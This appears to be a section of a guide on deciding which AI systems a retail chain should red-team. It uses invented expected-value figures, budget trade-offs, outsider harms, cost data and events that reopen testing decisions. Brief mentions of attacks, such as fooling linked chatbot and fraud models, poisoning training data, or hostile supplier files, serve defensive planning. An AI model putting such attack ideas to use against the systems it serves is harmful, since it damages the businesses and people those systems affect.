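Suppose a US retail chain has 30 tester-days available and five systems still on its list after the first two steps. Its refund chatbot can approve refunds, and its fraud model scores card payments. A document assistant uses suppliers' files to answer staff questions. A hiring model ranks applicants, and a maintenance model predicts breakdowns in the warehouses. The maintenance model stays on the list because a repair contractor supplies some of its data and earns more when the model predicts a fault.

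The value of testing a system is the loss that the company can expect the test to prevent:

value = chance of a serious flaw × chance of finding it × chance of fixing it × loss

Each chance assumes that the previous step happened. The second is the chance that the red team finds a serious flaw that other tests missed. The loss is what the company expects the flaw to cost if it isn't fixed. These figures can be multiplied because a probability of 0.6 really is twice 0.3, and $400,000 is twice $200,000. All the figures are invented.

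| System | Flaw | Found | Fixed | Loss | Value | Days | Value per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund chatbot | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | $400,000 | $172,800 | 10 | $17,280 |
| Fraud model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | $3,000,000 | $270,000 | 20 | $13,500 |
| Document assistant | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | $250,000 | $78,750 | 8 | $9,844 |
| Hiring model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | $1,500,000 | $126,000 | 15 | $8,400 |
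| Maintenance model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | $500,000 | $22,500 | 10 | $2,250 |

The chatbot is most likely to have a serious flaw, and the flaw would be easy to find and fix. The fraud model is half as likely to have one, and fixing the flaw might make the model less accurate, but testing the fraud model is worth more because so much money depends on it.

The company then looks for the set of systems with the highest total value that can be tested within 30 days. Five systems give only 32 possible sets, so a spreadsheet can check them all. The table shows some of the better ones. Its last column covers the case where validators have already found most of the fraud model's flaws, which lowers the red team's chance of finding a new one from 0.5 to 0.2 and the value of the test to $108,000.

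| Set | Days | Value | Value if validators have found most fraud-model flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and fraud model | 30 | $442,800 | $280,800 |
| Fraud model and document assistant | 28 | $348,750 | $186,750 |
| Chatbot and hiring model | 25 | $298,800 | $298,800 |
| Chatbot, document assistant and maintenance model | 28 | $274,050 | $274,050 |
| Chatbot and document assistant | 18 | $251,550 | $251,550 |

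With the original figures, the best choice is the chatbot and the fraud model. A company that tested only generative AI would choose the last set in the table, giving up $191,250 of expected value and leaving 12 tester-days unused. The example illustrates how much expected value a company can lose by excluding a system before anyone has estimated the loss, but its numbers are invented, so it isn't evidence that traditional systems generally deserve more attention.

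If the validators have done their work well, the chatbot and the hiring model become the best choices. The company needs to ask the validators what they've found before it finalizes the list, so that it knows how much a red team could add by testing the fraud model.

Picking systems in order of value per day can miss the most valuable set. In the second case, a company using this method would pick the chatbot and the document assistant, have too few days left for the hiring model, and add the maintenance model instead. That set is worth $274,050, which is $24,750 less than the best set. With three more days, the company could test the chatbot, document assistant and hiring model together, for a total of $377,550. This is $78,750 more than the best set possible in the current time, which gives a manager good reason to find the extra days.

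### Splitting the days and combining the tests

The calculation assumes that each test either runs for its full length or doesn't run, but a team can often stop early. Suppose each day of testing has the same chance of finding a system's flaw. If a ten-day test of the chatbot finds the flaw 80% of the time, the first five days would find it about 55% of the time and so provide more than two thirds of the test's value.

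On that assumption, the company could do slightly better than its original best set by spending 20 days on the fraud model, six on the chatbot and four on the document assistant, for a total of about $454,600. If a third exercise needed a day or two to set up, that could easily cancel out the gain of about $12,000. Still, a short first look is often sensible for a system the company knows very little about. If it turns up nothing interesting, the remaining days can go elsewhere.

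The values also can't always be added up. If the chatbot sends each refund request through the fraud model, an attacker may have to fool both, and fixing either one would stop the attack. Adding the two values would count that loss twice. But testing both together may reveal an attack that neither test would find alone. The Federal Reserve recommends assessing models in aggregate as well as individually, because they can depend on each other or share the same data. A team can treat the two linked systems as one entry with its own loss and number of days.

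### Testing the guesses

These inputs are all hard to know. If all four of the fraud model's inputs are 30% too high, the result is nearly three times what it should be (1.3⁴ is about 2.9). A result such as $442,800 looks far more exact than the guesses used to calculate it.

A better guess matters only if it would change the choice. With the other figures fixed, the fraud model stays in the best set until its value falls below $126,000, the value of the hiring model. That would happen if the chance of finding a new flaw were below about 0.23, or if the loss were under $1.4 million. The chatbot could lose more than half its value and still be in the best set, while the maintenance model would have to be worth nearly eight times as much to join it.

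So the company should refine the fraud model's figures and leave the maintenance model's as they are. An afternoon with the validators could settle whether the chance of finding a new flaw is closer to 0.5 or 0.2. The fraud department can probably estimate the loss from past cases.

The other inputs should improve with experience. If the red team found serious flaws in six of the last ten chatbots it tested, 0.6 is a reasonable first estimate of the chance that the next one has them, though slightly too low if the team missed some. Planting known flaws in a copy of a system shows how often testers find them. The company can estimate the chance of fixing a flaw from its records of how many earlier findings it fixed, and how quickly. Until this data exists, people should make their estimates separately before comparing them, because the first number mentioned tends to influence the rest.

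Underestimating the chance of fixing can also push a system too far down the list. If a supplier refuses to change its model, a company might enter 0.1 and never test the product, even though it could still remove a permission, add an approval step or change supplier. A low number is justified only if the company would keep using the system unchanged after a bad result. In that case someone senior should say so, because the company would be accepting any flaws before anyone had looked for them.

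### Losses that fall on other people

The table counts only the company's own losses, so the calculation can give too little weight to systems that mostly hurt other people. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 has a similar limit because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. Microsoft's criteria for sensitive uses, by contrast, concern harm to individuals and their rights.

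Suppose a flaw in the hiring model wrongly rejects 400 applicants, each of whom loses $5,000 in wages before finding another job. That adds $2 million to the $1.5 million the company would lose. The value of testing the model rises from $126,000 to $294,000, and the best set of systems to test becomes the chatbot and the hiring model, with tests worth a combined $466,800.

But the fraud model can hurt outsiders too. If its flaw would also cost honest customers $300,000, for example because the model holds their urgent payments, its value rises to $297,000 and it moves back into the best set. The company therefore has to count outsiders' losses for every system, or its ranking will favour the systems for which someone happened to consider them.

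Money is a poor measure of some harms. A fake nude of an employee might cost the company a modest settlement but affect the employee for years. A company could put a dollar value on a teenager's suicide, but a companion chatbot's rank would then depend almost entirely on that value, and few people would accept leaving the chatbot untested because its operator had chosen a low one.

It seems better to reserve some testing days for systems that could plausibly kill, seriously injure or sexually exploit someone, and to choose among them by the chance of preventing that harm. The remaining days can go to the systems with the highest monetary value. Someone still has to judge how many days to reserve, but this approach makes that judgement visible. People from outside the product team should help make it, because the team doesn't pay for the harm from its own budget.

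### Prices and staff

Public figures on the cost of red-teaming are scarce. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* gives a range from $25,000 for basic automated testing to $200,000 for an assessment of everything from the model to the infrastructure around it. Forrester, an analyst firm that also sells advice on the subject, says the price depends on scope, scale and method. The article appears to date from 2025, so prices may have changed.

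A $200,000 assessment would cost more than it was worth for every system in the example except the fraud model, even if it worked as well as the company's own testers. Basic automated testing of the document assistant looks more reasonable. It would cost about $25,000 and be worth $33,750 if it had a 0.3 chance of finding the flaw instead of 0.7. For the maintenance model, even the cheapest test would cost more than the expected benefit of $22,500.

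Forrester also warns that companies often leave infrastructure and programming interfaces untested because of cost. A cheap automated test may cover only the model, so the buyer should ask which parts of the system it covers before using 0.3 or any other figure.

Staffing figures are even harder to compare. The Star's *Microsoft boosts responsible AI team from 350 to 400 personnel* (2024) reports that more than half of Microsoft's 400 responsible AI staff worked on it full-time. That total covers far more than red-teaming, so it doesn't show how many testers Microsoft needed.

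In the year its 2026 report covers, even Microsoft got outside help from ten firms with general expertise in AI risk and red-teaming, and from eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A retailer is unlikely to need weapons experts, but it could do the same on a smaller scale by keeping a few testers who know its systems and hiring a clinician for the week they test how a chatbot responds to people in distress.

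### Recording what the team left out

In the original example, the company doesn't test three of its five systems. For each, it should record the estimates, the reason, the person who made the decision and any temporary protection. The entry for the document assistant might read:

> The head of security decided not to test the assistant this quarter. An 8-day test had an estimated value of $78,750, less than testing the chatbot or the fraud model. Suppliers can upload files, so staff will approve each upload until the test. The decision will be reviewed in April, or earlier if the assistant gains a new tool.

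The temporary protection matters most. When a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the Federal Reserve suggests paying more attention to the model's limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use. The approval step on the retailer's email assistant is one such control.

A record also shows whether a system was left out for a good reason or because nobody understood it. It should give a reason that someone can check, such as "low exposure" rather than "low priority". If the reason is that the model is too weak to carry out the attack, the record should name the model version, because an update may make the model capable of it.

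### Events that reopen the decision

SR 26-2 allows a bank to limit its work on models it considers immaterial to little more than identifying them, monitoring their performance and watching for conditions that could make them material. A red-team programme can treat the systems it leaves out similarly, and list the events that would return them to the ranking.

| Event | Example | What the team should reconsider |
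|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier replaces the model behind the document assistant | Results that depended on the old model, in every application that uses it |
| New data source | The hiring model starts to use applicants' social media | Who can influence the input, and whether they could poison the training data |
| New tool | The document assistant can now send email | Authority and impact, before anyone switches the tool on |
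| New audience | An internal chatbot opens to customers | Exposure, and which users might get hurt |
| Incident | A similar assistant at another company leaks invoices | The chance of a flaw, and whether the same attack works here |

The same events apply to systems that have passed a test, since a good result covers only the version and setting the team tested. A new purpose can count as a new audience. For example, if the chain starts using its hiring model to choose which employees to dismiss, the model now affects existing employees as well as applicants, and a flaw may do much more harm.

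An event should prompt a new decision about whether to test, but not automatically trigger a full test. Suppose a company runs 20 applications on one model, and the supplier releases four versions a year. If each full retest takes three days, retesting every application after every release would take 240 tester-days a year. Spending half an hour reviewing each application's inventory entry after each release would take 40 hours a year and would show which applications need more work.

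Some systems may go years without any of these events, while attackers get better tools. So each entry also needs a review date, perhaps after a year for most systems and six months for those that outsiders can reach.

The team also needs time for surprises, but reserving it can be expensive. If the chain of shops kept five of its 30 days in reserve, it could no longer test both the chatbot and the fraud model. The best set it could test in the remaining 25 days would be the chatbot and the hiring model, which is worth $144,000 less. The chain would probably do better to use all 30 days and arrange in advance for an outside firm to handle anything urgent.
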